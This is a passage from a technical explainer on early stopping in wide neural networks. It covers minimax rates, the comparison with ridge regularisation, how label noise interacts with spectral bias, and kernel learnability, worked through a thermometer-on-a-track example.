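Training long enough to learn frequency 40 reduces the total error only if its squared coefficient exceeds about 0.07, although the noise in its own two modes adds only 0.002 to the error. Waves with squared coefficients between these two values are real and detectable, but the best-stopped network leaves them mostly unlearned.

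More data lowers the threshold, because each mode the network fits adds σ²/n of error from noise. With 100,000 thermometers and the original weak wave, the best stopping time is about 3,400. By then the network has learned 88% of the wave, and the excess error is 0.0013, 20 times lower than with 1,000 thermometers.

### The best possible rate

The best stopping time in the example depends on coefficients that nobody knows before training. A theory that doesn't assume their values has to bound the worst-case error over a class of targets.

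The usual class consists of targets for which

Σ_k θ_k²/λ_k ≤ R²

for some fixed R. The division by λ_k makes weight in slowly learned modes count for more. Each term of the missed signal equals λ_k exp(−2λ_k t) multiplied by θ_k²/λ_k, and the function λ exp(−2λt) is never larger than 1/(2et), where e ≈ 2.718. The missed signal is therefore at most R²/(2et). With λ_k = 1/k², the fitted noise grows in proportion to σ²√t/n. The first falls with t and the second rises, and they balance when t is proportional to n^(2/3). Both are then proportional to n^(−2/3).

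For the original three waves, R² = 1 + 6.25 + 16 = 23.25, and the two bounds add up to at most 0.049 if training stops at t = 257. The true minimum was 0.026. For the strong wave at frequency 40, R² is 407 and the guaranteed bound is 0.129, while the true minimum was 0.112. The worst-case bound is within a factor of two of the true minimum in both cases.

The same rate holds for actual networks, provided they are wide enough. *Generalization Ability of Wide Neural Networks on ℝ* (Lai, Xu and colleagues, 2023) proves this for ReLU networks with one hidden layer and a single input on an interval. The eigenvalues of the neural tangent kernel fall as 1/j², where j is the mode's place in the order, and stopping at a time proportional to n^(2/3) brings the excess error down to the order of n^(−2/3) with high probability. This rate is minimax-optimal, meaning that, up to a constant factor, no method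 can guarantee a smaller error for every target in the class. At this rate, cutting the error to a quarter takes eight times the data. The thermometer example roughly follows it, since 100 times the data lowered the error by a factor of 20, compared with the predicted 21.5.

Most of the proof shows that a wide network stays close to its kernel counterpart. Earlier results had established this for one input at a time. Lai and Xu's group showed it for all inputs and all training times at once, which the proof requires because the excess error is an average over inputs.

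This kind of optimality concerns performance on the worst target in a class. The estimator that was given the three frequencies beat the best-stopped network by a factor of four or more, which is consistent with that optimality because the estimator had extra information. A method that can learn such information from the data may also do better on many particular targets.

### Stopping without held-out data

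Choosing the stopping time on held-out examples leaves less data for training. In *Early stopping and non-parametric regression*, Raskutti, Wainwright and Yu (2013) proposed a stopping rule for kernel methods that uses only the training data. They proved that it reaches the minimax rate for several function classes, including functions with a bounded number of well-behaved derivatives. In their simulations, it compared favourably with a rule based on held-out data and one based on a formula that estimates the test error.

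A version for neural networks appears in work by Yang and Li (2024), in *Gradient Descent Finds Over-Parameterized Neural Networks with Sharp Generalization for Nonparametric Regression*. After rearranging, their rule is to stop just before

(σ²/n) Σ_k min(λ_k t, 1)

becomes larger than 1/t. The sum counts the modes fitted so far, with the slower ones counting fractionally, so the left side approximates the noise that the network has let in. The right side is the order of magnitude of the signal it may still be missing, for a target in the class above with R near 1.

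For 1,000 thermometers this rule gives t = 40 and an excess error of 0.032, against the best possible 0.026. That is a good result for a rule that needs only the eigenvalues and the noise level. But the rule doesn't depend on the target's coefficients, so it would also give t = 40 for the strong wave at frequency 40. The error there would be 0.26, more than twice the minimum, and held-out readings would have shown that training should continue. The guarantee is about how the error shrinks as n grows, so at any particular n the error can still exceed the minimum by a constant factor of this size.

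### What "matched" assumes

A target is matched to the kernel if Σ θ_k²/λ_k is finite, which means it belongs to the kernel's reproducing kernel Hilbert space. With λ_k = 1/k², the sum is Σ k²θ_k², which is proportional to the target's average squared slope. So a matched temperature curve can change direction abruptly, but it cannot jump from one value to another.

Being matched guarantees little by itself, because any finite sum of waves qualifies, including one with a strong wave at frequency 40. Only R² reflects how hard the target is to learn. The weak wave at frequency 40 has less than 1% of the variance of the true temperature but contributes 16 of the 23.25 in R². The theorem still applies to targets with high-frequency structure, but the error it allows grows in proportion to how heavily the kernel penalizes that structure. For a given amount of data, a large R² can make the guarantee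 useless.

The condition becomes much stricter in higher dimensions. On a sphere in d-dimensional space, the eigenvalue at frequency k falls as k^(−d), so a matched function needs roughly d/2 derivatives. With d = 10, a wave at frequency 40 adds about 10^16 times as much to R² as a wave of the same size at frequency 1. The error for matched functions falls as n^(−d/(2d−1)), or about n^(−0.53) for d = 10, so reducing the error to a quarter takes about 14 times as much data.

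That rate avoids the difficulty of learning functions of many variables only because the class of functions it covers shrinks as the dimension grows. Yang and Li note that if the target merely has a bounded slope, the best possible rate is n^(−2/(2+d)). For ten inputs that is n^(−1/6), so cutting the error to a quarter requires about 4,000 times as much data. Which rate is relevant depends on the target, and the theory of early stopping does not guarantee that real targets are smooth.

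Theorists measure a target's smoothness by a number β for which Σ θ_k²/λ_k^(2β) is finite. Matched targets have β = 1/2, smoother ones have larger values, and rougher ones smaller. If the eigenvalues fall as j^(−1/γ), the best possible rate is n^(−2β/(2β+γ)), which is n^(−2/3) for matched targets under the 1/k² law, where γ = 1/2. Early stopping reaches this rate for some unmatched targets too, but the proofs for neural networks require 2β + γ > 1. Under the 1/k² law, that means β must be above 1/4. This narrowly excludes a temperature with a jump in it, whose coefficients shrink as 1/k, because its β must be below 1/4.

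### Residual and deep networks

Theorists have since extended the result for one hidden layer to most standard fully connected architectures. In *Generalization Ability of Wide Residual Networks*, Lai, Yu and colleagues (2023) studied residual networks, in which shortcut connections carry each layer's input past it. With inputs spread evenly over a sphere and a matched target, stopping at the right time gives the optimal rate, n^(−d/(2d−1)). This paper and the one on the interval both prove that a network trained until it fits the data exactly generalises poorly.

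Yang and Li removed the assumption about how the inputs are distributed. For one hidden layer and any bounded set of inputs, they obtained the same rate as the corresponding kernel method. They also derived the stopping time and a minimum width that depends only on the number of examples and inputs. When the eigenvalues fall as j^(−2α), the stopping time is proportional to n^(2α/(2α+1)) and the error to n^(−2α/(2α+1)). They trained only the first layer, so the optimal rate doesn't require training all of the weights.

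Proofs for ordinary deep networks took longer. *Optimal Rates for Generalization of Gradient Descent Methods with Deep Neural Networks* (Zhou, Wang and colleagues, 2026) proved the rate n^(−2β/(2β+γ)), up to logarithmic factors, for deep ReLU networks trained by gradient descent or by stochastic gradient descent, which uses one randomly chosen example at each step. For gradient descent the number of steps is about n^(1/(2β+γ)), which is again n^(2/3) in the basic case. *Minimax-Optimal Generalization Bounds for Smooth Deep Neural Networks* (Zhou, Wang and colleagues, 2026), by a related group, covered smooth activations such as tanh. It bounded the squared distance between the network and its kernel counterpart by a quantity proportional to (ηT)^4/m, where η is the step size, T the number of steps and m the width. Earlier optimal results for smooth deep networks were for sums of many small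 networks, not a single network.

These proofs require enormous widths. For a matched target under the 1/k² law, the theorem for deep ReLU networks needs a width of order n^10, which for 1,000 examples is 10^30 units per layer, before counting the factors for depth and input size. The theorem for smooth activations needs about n^(10/3), or 10^10 units, times a factor that grows exponentially with depth. These widths are sufficient, but real networks may well follow the kernel at much smaller ones, as the experiments on simple targets suggested. Both proofs rely on the network behaving like a fixed kernel. They establish that deep networks and networks with shortcuts still reach the optimal rate in that regime, but not that a network whose kernel adapts to the data does equally well or better.

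### Early stopping and ridge regularisation

The standard alternative to early stopping is ridge regularisation: train to the end, but add a penalty for large weights to the loss. For a kernel method, a penalty of strength ρ leads to the share

λ_k / (λ_k + ρ)

of each estimated coefficient. This is another soft low-pass filter, and it resembles early stopping most closely when ρ = 1/t. Both shares then depend only on the product λ_k t.

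| λ_k t | Share with early stopping | Share with ridge, ρ = 1/t |
|---|---|---|
| 0.1 | 0.10 | 0.09 |
| 1 | 0.63 | 0.50 |
| 2 | 0.86 | 0.67 |
| 5 | 0.99 | 0.83 |
| 10 | 1.00 | 0.91 |

The two filters nearly agree on modes the network has barely begun to fit. They differ on the easy modes, which early stopping fits almost completely, whereas ridge regression always shrinks every mode at least slightly. Ali and colleagues point out that no choice of ρ for each t makes the filters equal.

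Early stopping is nevertheless equivalent to a penalty with a different strength for each mode. In Ali and colleagues' formula, the strength for mode k is

λ_k / (exp(λ_k t) − 1),

which is close to 1/t for slow modes and close to zero for fast-learned ones. At t = 65 in the thermometer example, that comes to 0.0151 at frequency 40 and 0.0032 at frequency 5, and is practically zero at frequency 1. Ridge with ρ = 1/65 uses 0.0154 for all three. *Estimating Implicit Regularization in Deep Learning* (2026) checked this kind of equivalence numerically. Its method estimated the hidden penalty in a linear regression stopped after 500 steps, and solving the regression with that penalty gave back the weights of the stopped model.

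Ali and colleagues also proved that a network stopped at time t has at most 1.69 times the error of ridge with ρ = 1/t. The proof compares the two methods in each mode. Since exp(−x) ≤ 1/(1 + x), early stopping misses no more signal than ridge. Since 1 − exp(−x) is never more than 1.2985 times x/(1 + x), early stopping fits at most 1.2985² = 1.69 times as much noise. The bound holds for any target when the error is measured at the training inputs. For new inputs, Ali and colleagues proved it only on average over targets drawn from an evenly spread distribution, and they could not tell whether it holds for every target.

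*Risk Comparisons in Linear Regression* (Wu, Bartlett and colleagues, 2025) largely settled that question. It showed that, for linear regression with random inputs and a bounded signal-to-noise ratio, gradient descent stopped at a good time is never worse than ridge regression by more than a constant factor, which may be larger than 1.69. The proof averages over the signs of the target's coefficients as a technical device, but it no longer assumes that the coefficients are evenly spread.

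There is no such limit in the other direction. When β is greater than 1, ridge can fall behind by a power of n even with the best ρ. The last rows of the table show why. For a very smooth target, nearly all of the signal is in the first few modes, and ridge recovers those accurately only with a weak penalty, which lets noise through in the others. With eigenvalues of 1/k² and β = 2, early stopping reaches n^(−8/9), while there are targets for which ridge cannot beat n^(−4/5). Leaving constants aside, these rates differ by a factor of 3.4 at a million examples, so the gap grows slowly.

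Ridge is better than early stopping when the squared coefficients θ_k² are proportional to λ_k. The ideal share for a single mode, which balances its signal against its noise, is θ_k²/(θ_k² + σ²/n). In this case, that is the ridge filter for a suitable ρ, so no other choice of shares can beat it. Ali and colleagues found that early stopping at its best time then has an error at most 22% higher, and in a simulation with 500 examples and 1,000 weights the difference was 0.4%. *Implicit vs. explicit regularization for high-dimensional gradient descent* (2025) finds that in high-dimensional linear models, optimal ridge can come close to the best attainable error but optimal early stopping cannot. The two results are compatible because a method's error can be a constant factor above the best attainable error and still shrink at the optimal rate.

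The optimal rates don't guarantee that early-stopped gradient descent does as well as stochastic gradient descent on every problem. Wu and colleagues constructed a problem with one strong direction and a very large number of weak ones, on which full-dataset gradient descent has an error of at least order n^(−0.2) at every stopping time. Stochastic gradient descent reaches about log(n)/n after using each example once. Such a large difference requires eigenvalues that fall very slowly or have a gap. For eigenvalues that follow a power law such as 1/k², Wu and colleagues proved that well-stopped gradient descent is never worse than a single stochastic pass by more than a constant factor.

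On the track with 1,000 thermometers, the best ridge penalty gives an excess error of 0.032 for the weak wave at frequency 40, compared with 0.026 for early stopping. For the strong wave, the errors are 0.115 and 0.112. Ridge ranks the modes by the same eigenvalues, so it too can't recover the wave without also fitting the noise below frequency 40.

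## Whether noise is high frequency and signal low

A very wide network trained with early stopping acts as a low-pass filter on its data. Such a filter removes noise only if most of the noise lies above the cutoff and most of the signal below it. The usual argument that spectral bias protects against noise depends on both conditions and on the fact that gradient descent learns low frequencies first.

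Xu and colleagues made this argument in 2018, in one of the first papers to describe the bias. When training data are noisy, they wrote, "the small-amplitude high-frequency components are easier to be contaminated". They illustrated this by sampling a sine wave, rounded to the nearest 0.5, at 300 points with random errors of standard deviation 0.1. A tanh network fitted these samples almost exactly, but its error on 6,000 test points fell at first and then rose. When the test error was lowest, the network had captured the large low-frequency peak, where the spectra of the training and test data agreed. At higher frequencies the two spectra differed, and further training fitted the noise there.

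The tendency to learn low frequencies first is a property of the network, and there is good evidence for it in simple settings. The other two premises, that noise is high frequency and that signal is low frequency, are about the data, so they may hold for one dataset and fail for another.

### Flat noise and a fading signal

The claim that noise is high frequency has a strong and a weak form. In the strong form, noise is mostly rapid variation. In the weak form, noise only has to be larger than the signal at high frequencies, which can happen just because the signal fades there. Xu and colleagues needed only the weak form. So did Basri and colleagues, who argued that gradient descent may smooth data as engineers do, because noise commonly has much larger high-frequency components than the signal.

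Independent errors with variance σ² in n measurements contribute σ²/n to every mode, slow or fast, so noise is not inherently high frequency. It can still exceed the signal at high frequencies if the signal fades as frequency rises. Suppose 1,000 thermometers on a circular track each have noise variance 1, so that every mode carries 0.001 of noise. If the signal's squared coefficients are 1/k⁴ at frequency k, the signal is larger than the noise up to frequency 5 and smaller from frequency 6 upwards. With 100,000 thermometers, the signal is larger up to frequency 17. The frequency at which noise exceeds the signal depends on the amount of data and on how quickly the signal fades. A network that stopped at frequency 5 with the larger dataset would miss structure that the data could support.

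### Waves added to handwritten digits

Rahaman and colleagues added waves as noise to the labels of handwritten digits, choosing the frequency so they could test both the favourable and the unfavourable case. The wave was β sin(k‖x‖), where β sets the height, k sets the frequency, and ‖x‖ is the length of the vector of 784 pixel values. The wave therefore rises and falls as the overall brightness of the image increases.

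Only a low-frequency wave substantially raised the lowest error the network reached on held-out images. With a high-frequency wave, the held-out error dipped before the network had learned the wave, and the dip became more pronounced as the frequency k increased.

One of the frequencies counted as high was k = 0.5. By the published formula, that wave completes only about two cycles between a blank image and an entirely white one, since ‖x‖ runs from 0 to 28. A wave that would look slow on a graph can evidently still be hard for a network to learn, which fits the steep growth of learning time with frequency when inputs have many dimensions.

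In a follow-up experiment, Rahaman and colleagues tracked what the network had learned at each stage, using the eigenfunctions of a Gaussian kernel instead of Fourier coefficients. A Gaussian kernel is a standard measure of similarity that decays with distance. On a line, its eigenfunctions resemble sine waves of increasing frequency, so their rank n can stand in for frequency. The added noise had coefficients proportional to n², which puts 97% of its power in the higher-frequency half of the eigenfunctions.

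The network matched the spectrum of the clean target at around iteration 200, about when its validation error was lowest. It then learned the higher-frequency modes, and its training error kept falling while its validation error rose. The validation images were the training images with their original labels, so the validation error measures how well the network removed noise from the labels it was trained on, not how well it predicted labels for new images.

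Neither experiment can show whether real noise is high frequency. But Rahaman and colleagues point out that an earlier study of memorisation found the same dip with independent noise, which has a flat spectrum, so the dip doesn't require mostly high-frequency noise.

### Errors that neighbours share

Noise has a flat spectrum when its errors are independent, but the errors of real instruments often are not. Suppose 20 data loggers each record 50 neighbouring thermometers, and the only errors are the loggers' calibration errors, again with variance 1. Each reading is as unreliable as before, but the 50 thermometers on each logger now share the same error.

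For a wave much longer than a block of 50, the shared errors add up instead of cancelling, so the noise variance in its coefficient is 50σ²/n, or 0.05. This is 50 times the variance from independent errors. At frequency 20, a whole cycle fits into each block, so the shared errors cancel and the noise variance is zero.

This makes early stopping much less effective in the earlier example with true waves at frequencies 1, 5 and 40. The lowest excess error, again counting only the sines and cosines, was 0.026 with independent errors and is about 0.33 with shared errors. The new minimum occurs at t = 2.5, when the network has learned 92% of the wave at frequency 1 but only 10% of the one at frequency 5. Training further would recover the second wave but would also fit even more of the loggers' errors.

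Held-out readings from the same loggers would not reveal the problem. They would contain the same errors, so the held-out loss would keep falling as the network fit those errors. An error that depends on position in a fixed way is technically signal, because the input predicts it, even though it is not the signal anyone wanted the network to learn.

### Labels flipped at random

For a classification example, suppose the thermometers report only +1 for warm and −1 for cold, and each label flips with probability p. The average label at a warm spot is then 1 − 2p, with variance 4p(1 − p). The flips therefore multiply the signal by 1 − 2p and add independent noise with a flat spectrum. On a graph, each flip is an isolated spike, and a spike contains waves of every frequency.

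With p = 0.15, the signal shrinks to 0.7 and the noise variance is 0.51. A fit that uses only the 17 slowest of 1,000 modes (the constant and the waves up to frequency 8) keeps 1.7% of that variance. Away from the boundaries between warm and cold, its output at a warm spot is about 0.7 ± 0.09. Classification depends only on the sign of the output, so the fit classifies almost every spot there correctly, even though 15% of its training labels are wrong.

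At p = 0.4 the output is 0.2 ± 0.13, and the sign is wrong about 6% of the time. At p = 0.45 it is wrong about 22% of the time, and at p = 0.5 the labels contain no information. *Robustness to Label Noise Depends on the Shape of the Noise Distribution* (2022) describes the same pattern, in which classification withstands noise up to a tipping point and then fails catastrophically, both for uniform flips and for flips whose probability depends on the class. With ten classes and flips spread evenly over the nine wrong ones, the right label remains the most common until 90% of the labels are wrong.

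For photographs, which do not lie on a circle, the same comparison can be made with the eigenvectors of a network's kernel. *Fine-Grained Analysis of Optimization and Generalization for Overparameterized Two-Layer Neural Networks* (2019) reports that correct labels align well with the eigenvectors that have the largest eigenvalues, while random labels project almost evenly onto all of them. *Image recognition from raw labels collected without annotators* (2019) makes the same point about correct and false labels. Correct labels are therefore concentrated in the modes that gradient descent learns early, while random labels are spread out like thermometer noise.

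Marreddy and Liu (2026), in *Label-NTK Alignments and A Tighter Convergence Bound in the NTK Regime*, explain the concentration using two images separated by a small angle θ. The kernel has two modes for this pair. One is the average of the two labels, which the network learns quickly. The other is the difference between the labels, which it learns slowly because the eigenvalue shrinks in proportion to θ. If similar images have similar labels, the difference is also at most proportional to θ, so its square is about as small as the square of the eigenvalue. Flipping one label makes the difference large however close the images are, and that difference lies entirely in the slow mode.

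Marreddy and Liu checked the prediction on CIFAR-10 with two five-layer networks, one convolutional and one fully connected. Outside the top few modes, the squared projection of the labels fell in proportion to the square of the eigenvalue, so a mode that takes ten times as long to learn accounts for about a hundredth as much of the labels. If this pattern held for all slower modes, the sum Σ θ_k²/λ_k would be finite and the target would be matched to the kernel, as the guarantees for early stopping require. But the measurements average over batches of 100 images and may miss fine structure that appears only in larger samples.

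### A proof that early stopping ignores wrong labels

Li, Soltanolkotabi and Oymak (2019), in *Gradient Descent with Early Stopping is Provably Robust to Label Noise*, found that a four-layer network trained on MNIST with early stopping gave nearly all its training images their true labels, even when half of the labels it had trained on were random. They also proved a version of this result for a simplified setting.

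The inputs fall into K tight clusters of roughly equal size, and all inputs in a cluster share the same true label. Each class is represented by a number between −1 and 1, and any two classes' numbers differ by at least δ. Up to a fraction ρ of the labels in each cluster may be wrong. The network has one hidden layer with a smooth activation function, and only its first-layer weights are trained.

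If all the points in a cluster coincide, the network must give them the same output, and the squared error is lowest when that output is the average of their labels. Replacing a fraction ρ of the labels moves the average by at most 2ρ, which is at most δ/4 when ρ is at most δ/8. The output would have to move by more than δ/2 to be closer to another class, so a margin of δ/4 remains to allow for clusters with some width and a network that has not quite converged.

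When the points differ slightly, the network can in principle fit the wrong labels too, but slowly. Li and colleagues show that the part of the error shared by a whole cluster lies in directions with large eigenvalues, while the wrong labels mostly lie in directions with small ones. They also prove that fitting two points at most ε₀ apart whose labels differ by δ requires the weights to move a distance of order δ/ε₀ from where they started. In the main theorem, the required width and number of steps depend on the clusters, not on the number of examples. After that many steps, the output is nearest to the true class for every training point and for any new input close enough to a cluster centre.

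The theorem does not assume that the errors are random. It holds even if an adversary chooses them, as long as wrong labels remain a small minority in every cluster. The limit on ρ becomes stricter as the gap between classes narrows. With two classes at −1 and 1, a quarter of the labels in each cluster can be wrong. With ten classes spaced evenly between −1 and 1, the gaps are 2/9 and the limit falls below 3%. It is probably this low partly because the theorem codes classes as points on a line, whereas networks in practice use a separate output for each class.

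Real images are less neatly clustered than the theorem assumes, but they also produce only a few large singular values (the square roots of the kernel's eigenvalues, up to scale). Li and colleagues examined the derivatives of a network with 270,000 parameters on 10,000 images of aeroplanes and cars, and found only 10 to 20 singular values larger than a tenth of the largest. They also trained a residual network on CIFAR-10 with early stopping. When 30% of the labels were randomly corrupted, the wrongly labelled images mostly had larger losses than the others. At 50%, the losses of the two groups overlapped more.

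Randomly flipped labels may do limited damage even after a network has fitted them. In *The Effect of Label Noise on the Information Content of Neural Representations*, Umar, Nando Tezoh and colleagues (2025) compared the hidden layers of networks trained with and without wrong labels by checking whether images that are close neighbours in one network are also close in another. In large networks, moderate noise mainly degraded the final layer and left the hidden layers almost as informative as those trained without wrong labels. In *When is early stopping beneficial under label noise?*, Boncoraglio and Zdeborová (2026) gave 20% of the training images random labels and found that small networks needed early stopping, while large, deep ones essentially did not.

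### Mistakes that depend on the image

People who label photographs confuse images that look alike, and they often make the same mistake on similar images. *Learning with Noisy Labels Revisited* (2021) compared human annotations with known correct labels and found that the errors depend on the individual image as well as its class.

Networks fit label errors that depend on the input more easily than uniform random flips. *Beyond Class-Conditional Assumption* (2020) compared the two on MNIST and CIFAR-10 and found higher training accuracy with input-dependent errors at the same fraction of wrong labels. The kernel picture predicts this, because errors shared by similar images lie in modes that the network learns quickly.

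*Label Noise Types and Their Effects on Deep Learning* (2020) reports that ordinary networks handle uniform noise easily, and that errors that depend on an image's features do more damage than errors that depend only on its class. In *Robustness to Label Noise Depends on the Shape of the Noise Distribution*, feature-dependent errors significantly reduced accuracy at low noise levels. *How Does a Neural Network's Architecture Impact Its Robustness to Noisy Labels?* (2020) notes that many remedies for noisy labels rely on networks fitting the clean labels first, and that these remedies often work better on random noise than on realistic noise.

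An error on the track can be just as regular. If somebody puts the boundary between warm and cold in slightly the wrong place, 30 neighbouring thermometers out of 1,000 could have the wrong label. The table gives the share of power in the 17 slowest modes for this error and the other kinds. A network with λ_k = 1/k² has learned most of those modes by t = 65, the best stopping time for independent noise.

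| Kind of error | Share in the 17 slowest modes |
|---|---|
| A single wave at frequency 40 | 0% |
| Independent error at each thermometer | 1.7% |
| Labels flipped at random, apart from the shrinking of the signal | 1.7% |
| 30 neighbouring labels wrong | 48% |
| One shared error for each block of 50 thermometers | 70% |

Some systematic errors come from a misleading feature of the training data, such as a background that happens to appear with one class. *Shortcut Features as Top Eigenfunctions of NTK* (2026) identifies such features with the kernel modes that have the largest eigenvalues. A network would then learn the misleading feature before most of the real signal, so stopping training early would not remove it.

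Not every realistic error is of this kind. Jiang, Huang and colleagues (2019), in *Beyond Synthetic Noise*, gathered about 212,000 images from web searches, had people check each label, and built training sets in which between 0% and 80% of the labels were wrong. The wrongly labelled images looked more like true members of their class than randomly relabelled ones do, but many showed things that belong to none of the classes. Such an image contradicts few correct labels, so fitting it may do little harm. Jiang and colleagues also warn that small changes in how researchers generate artificial noise can lead to contradictory findings, which is a reason not to treat "realistic noise" as a single category.

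### How quickly a good classifier varies

Measurements also support the premise that the signal is low frequency. In 2019 Xu and colleagues computed the spectrum of the MNIST and CIFAR-10 labels along single directions in the space of images, and found it concentrated at low frequencies in each direction they tried. They could not test every direction, so they added a cruder test. For each image they took a weighted average of the labels of nearby images as the low-frequency part, and the remainder as the high-frequency part. They split the network's output in the same way. The error in the low-frequency part fell much faster during training, both for small networks and for VGG16, a large convolutional network.

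Their counterexample was the parity function, whose output is the product of ten inputs that are each 1 or −1. Changing any one input flips the sign of the output, so every point has the opposite output from all its nearest neighbours. A network trained on 200 of the 1,024 possible inputs got almost every frequency of the full function wrong. So the signal is low frequency in some tasks but not in all.

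Even for photographs, "low frequency" only partly describes the signal. Fridovich-Keil and colleagues used two methods to measure how fast image classifiers vary. The first extended the added-wave test to ten classes by blending each correct CIFAR-10 label with an even split over all classes, in a proportion that oscillated with the length of the image vector. They then compared the validation loss on clean labels with the loss on labels containing the same wave. The difference between these losses increases when the network starts to fit the wave. Networks learned slow waves almost immediately but did not learn sufficiently fast ones in 250 passes through the data. Wider networks fitted a given frequency more readily.

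The second method does not change the training labels. Fridovich-Keil and colleagues took two validation images, gradually blended one into the other in about 50 to 100 steps, and recorded the classifier's output at each step. The Fourier transform of these outputs gives the share of high frequencies along the path. On CIFAR-10 they used 200 pairs of images from each class and 200 pairs for every combination of two classes. They validated the method on known functions with waves of increasing frequency, and the measured share of high frequencies increased as expected.

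As training went on, the networks' outputs varied faster along paths between classes and more slowly along paths within a class. The six CIFAR-10 architectures all showed this contrast, and it was greater in the more accurate ones. It was also greater with more training data, with effective data augmentation (altered copies of the training images), and in a second network trained on the first one's predictions.

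The gap also widened during training in tests of ten models on ImageNet, a set of higher-resolution photographs in 1,000 classes. The frequency within classes sometimes fell, as it did for residual networks, and sometimes rose, though more slowly than between classes. For ResNet-50, the within-class frequency was higher in classes with more diverse images.

These results rule out the simplest version of the premise, in which the best classifier is the one that varies most slowly. The signal in classification is nearly flat over large regions and steep at the class boundaries between them, and an abrupt change from one constant value to another has components at all frequencies. The results don't prove that the frequency pattern causes accuracy, because they are correlations and blends of two photographs are not natural photographs.

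### What the neighbours agree on

The argument holds if it is restated in terms of agreement between neighbours. A network first learns what nearby examples have in common, and its kernel determines which examples count as nearby. Its early predictions therefore average out errors that are a small minority in every neighbourhood, whether random or deliberate. In a fit with 17 modes on 1,000 thermometers, each prediction in effect averages about 59 readings, which cuts the variance of independent noise by a factor of about 59. Averaging does not reduce an error that the neighbours share, so the network learns it as readily as the signal.

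In this version, the noise only has to be spread over many more modes than the signal occupies, and it doesn't have to be high frequency. More data helps against independent noise, but adding more thermometers to the same 20 loggers does not reduce the noise in the slow modes.

The same averaging removes real detail. Suppose that 20 neighbouring thermometers are warm, the rest of that part of the track is cold, and every label is correct. The fit with 17 modes gives about −0.33 at the centre of the warm stretch, so the network classifies it as cold. The method cannot distinguish a small group of unusual but correct examples from a small group of mistakes. Such groups are likely to occur in the diverse ImageNet classes, where the trained network varied faster.

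## What a fully trained network learns from noisy examples

An early-stopped network never fits its labels exactly. If training instead continues until the curve passes through every thermometer's reading, errors included, more training would no longer change the curve. The only remaining limit is then how much can be learned from n noisy examples.

### How the curve divides each pattern among the waves

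At 25 evenly spaced thermometers, a wave and its aliases can produce the same readings. For frequency 10, the aliases are 15, 35, 40 and so on. A curve that fits the readings exactly has to divide each sampled pattern among the frequencies that could have produced it.

For a very wide network that starts from zero output, the kernel settles the division. As Haas, Holzmüller and colleagues (2023) point out in *Mind the spikes*, a fully trained kernel method returns the interpolating curve with the smallest norm. This is the curve that minimises Σ a_k²/λ_k, where a_k is its coefficient in mode k. Fast waves have small eigenvalues, so putting weight on them is expensive. If the pattern has coefficient ĉ, the coefficients of the aliases must add up to ĉ (allowing for signs), and the cheapest way to do this gives each wave a share proportional to its eigenvalue:

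share of wave k = λ_k / (λ_k + the eigenvalues of all its aliases).

With λ_k = 1/k², the wave at frequency 1 keeps 99.5% of its pattern, the wave at frequency 3 keeps 95%, and the wave at frequency 10 keeps 57%. The network fits the other 43% of the frequency-10 pattern with false waves, more than half of it with the wave at frequency 15. So the eigenvalues that set the learning times also determine what the network learns from a limited number of examples, however long it trains.

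### Learnability

Simon, Dickens and colleagues (2021) generalized this share in *The Eigenlearning Framework* to the learnability L_i of a mode. To measure it, a network is trained to the end on n noise-free examples of a target that consists of that mode alone. L_i is the product of the target and the fitted curve, averaged over all inputs and many training sets. It ranges from 0 for a mode the network misses to 1 for a mode it recovers completely. On the evenly spaced track, the learnabilities of the waves below the limit are the shares just calculated.

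The shares within each group of aliases add up to 1, and 25 thermometers give 25 groups, so the learnabilities on the track add up to 25. Simon and colleagues proved that, for any kernel, the learnabilities of a complete set of orthogonal functions add up to exactly n if there is no ridge penalty, and to less than n if there is one.

This is because the fitted curve is always a weighted sum of n functions K(x, x_j), one for each example, and the method reproduces any target of that form perfectly. It therefore projects the target onto an n-dimensional space, and the diagonal entries of any such projection add up to n.

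Because total learnability is fixed, raising one mode's eigenvalue can only increase that mode's learnability and decrease that of the others. A kernel that recovers fast waves from few examples must therefore recover something else less well. Simon and colleagues checked the total on a circle of 10 points, using each of the 10 modes in turn as the target. It matched n exactly for kernel regression and approximately for wide networks with various depths and activation functions.

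If the thermometers stand at random positions, the neat groups of aliases disappear and every mode overlaps slightly with every other. To handle this case, theorists usually replace the values of the modes at the sample points with independent Gaussian random numbers, an assumption known as Gaussian universality. All modes then face the same amount of competition, κ, and

L_i = λ_i / (λ_i + κ), with κ chosen so that Σ_i L_i = n.

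For waves with λ_k = 1/k², the sum over all sines and cosines is very nearly π/√κ, so κ = π²/n². The table shows the resulting learnabilities.

| Frequency | n = 10 | n = 100 | n = 1,000 | n = 10,000 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.91 | 1.00 | 1.00 | 1.00 |
| 5 | 0.29 | 0.98 | 1.00 | 1.00 |
| 40 | 0.01 | 0.39 | 0.98 | 1.00 |
| 500 | 0.00 | 0.00 | 0.29 | 0.98 |

With n thermometers, a fully trained network learns half of the wave at frequency n/π, which is about 318 for 1,000 thermometers. The number of examples needed therefore grows in proportion to the frequency, whereas the learning time grows as its square. Many more examples are needed when the inputs have many dimensions. On a sphere, the counterpart of frequency is called degree, and Canatar, Bordelon and Pehlevan (2020), in *Spectral Bias and Task-Model Alignment Explain Generalization in Kernel Regression*, found that learning a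 pattern of degree l on a sphere in D dimensions takes about D^l examples.

Each additional example adds exactly one unit of learnability. In the equations of Simon and colleagues, this unit is split among the modes in proportion to L_i(1 − L_i). New thermometers therefore mostly help the network learn waves it has partly learned, and do little for those it has already learned or those far above the limit.

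The formula for L_i is the same as the ridge filter with κ as the penalty, even though training included no explicit penalty. Stopping at time t resembles using a ridge penalty of 1/t, so training time matters only while 1/t is larger than κ. After that, the number of examples limits the fit. For 1,000 thermometers, this change happens at t of about 101,000.

Simon and colleagues used this to explain a 2020 experiment in which a network's error early in training hardly depended on the size of its training set. They repeated the experiment with a residual network on CIFAR-10 and matched it with kernel regression on handwritten digits. In the kernel version, the error curve for each training-set size separated from the common curve at about the predicted time.

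### The test error

The same theory gives the test error, here including the noise σ² in a fresh reading:

E = E₀ (Σ_i (1 − L_i)² θ_i² + σ²)

E₀ = n / (n − Σ_i L_i²).

The sum in the first line is the signal the network has missed, where θ_i is the target's true coefficient in mode i. Signal in a mode with zero learnability adds θ_i² to the sum and is indistinguishable from noise, because the network can't predict either.

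E₀ is the factor by which fitting the labels exactly inflates both terms. It comes from errors in one mode disturbing the estimates of the others. On the evenly spaced track, noise contributes L_i²σ²/n to the error in mode i. At random positions, Simon and colleagues find that the contribution is L_i²E/n, with the whole test error in place of σ², because the signal missed in other modes and the noise fitted there also contaminate the estimate. Adding everything up gives

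E = Σ_i (1 − L_i)² θ_i² + σ² + E Σ_i L_i²/n

and solving for E produces the formula above.

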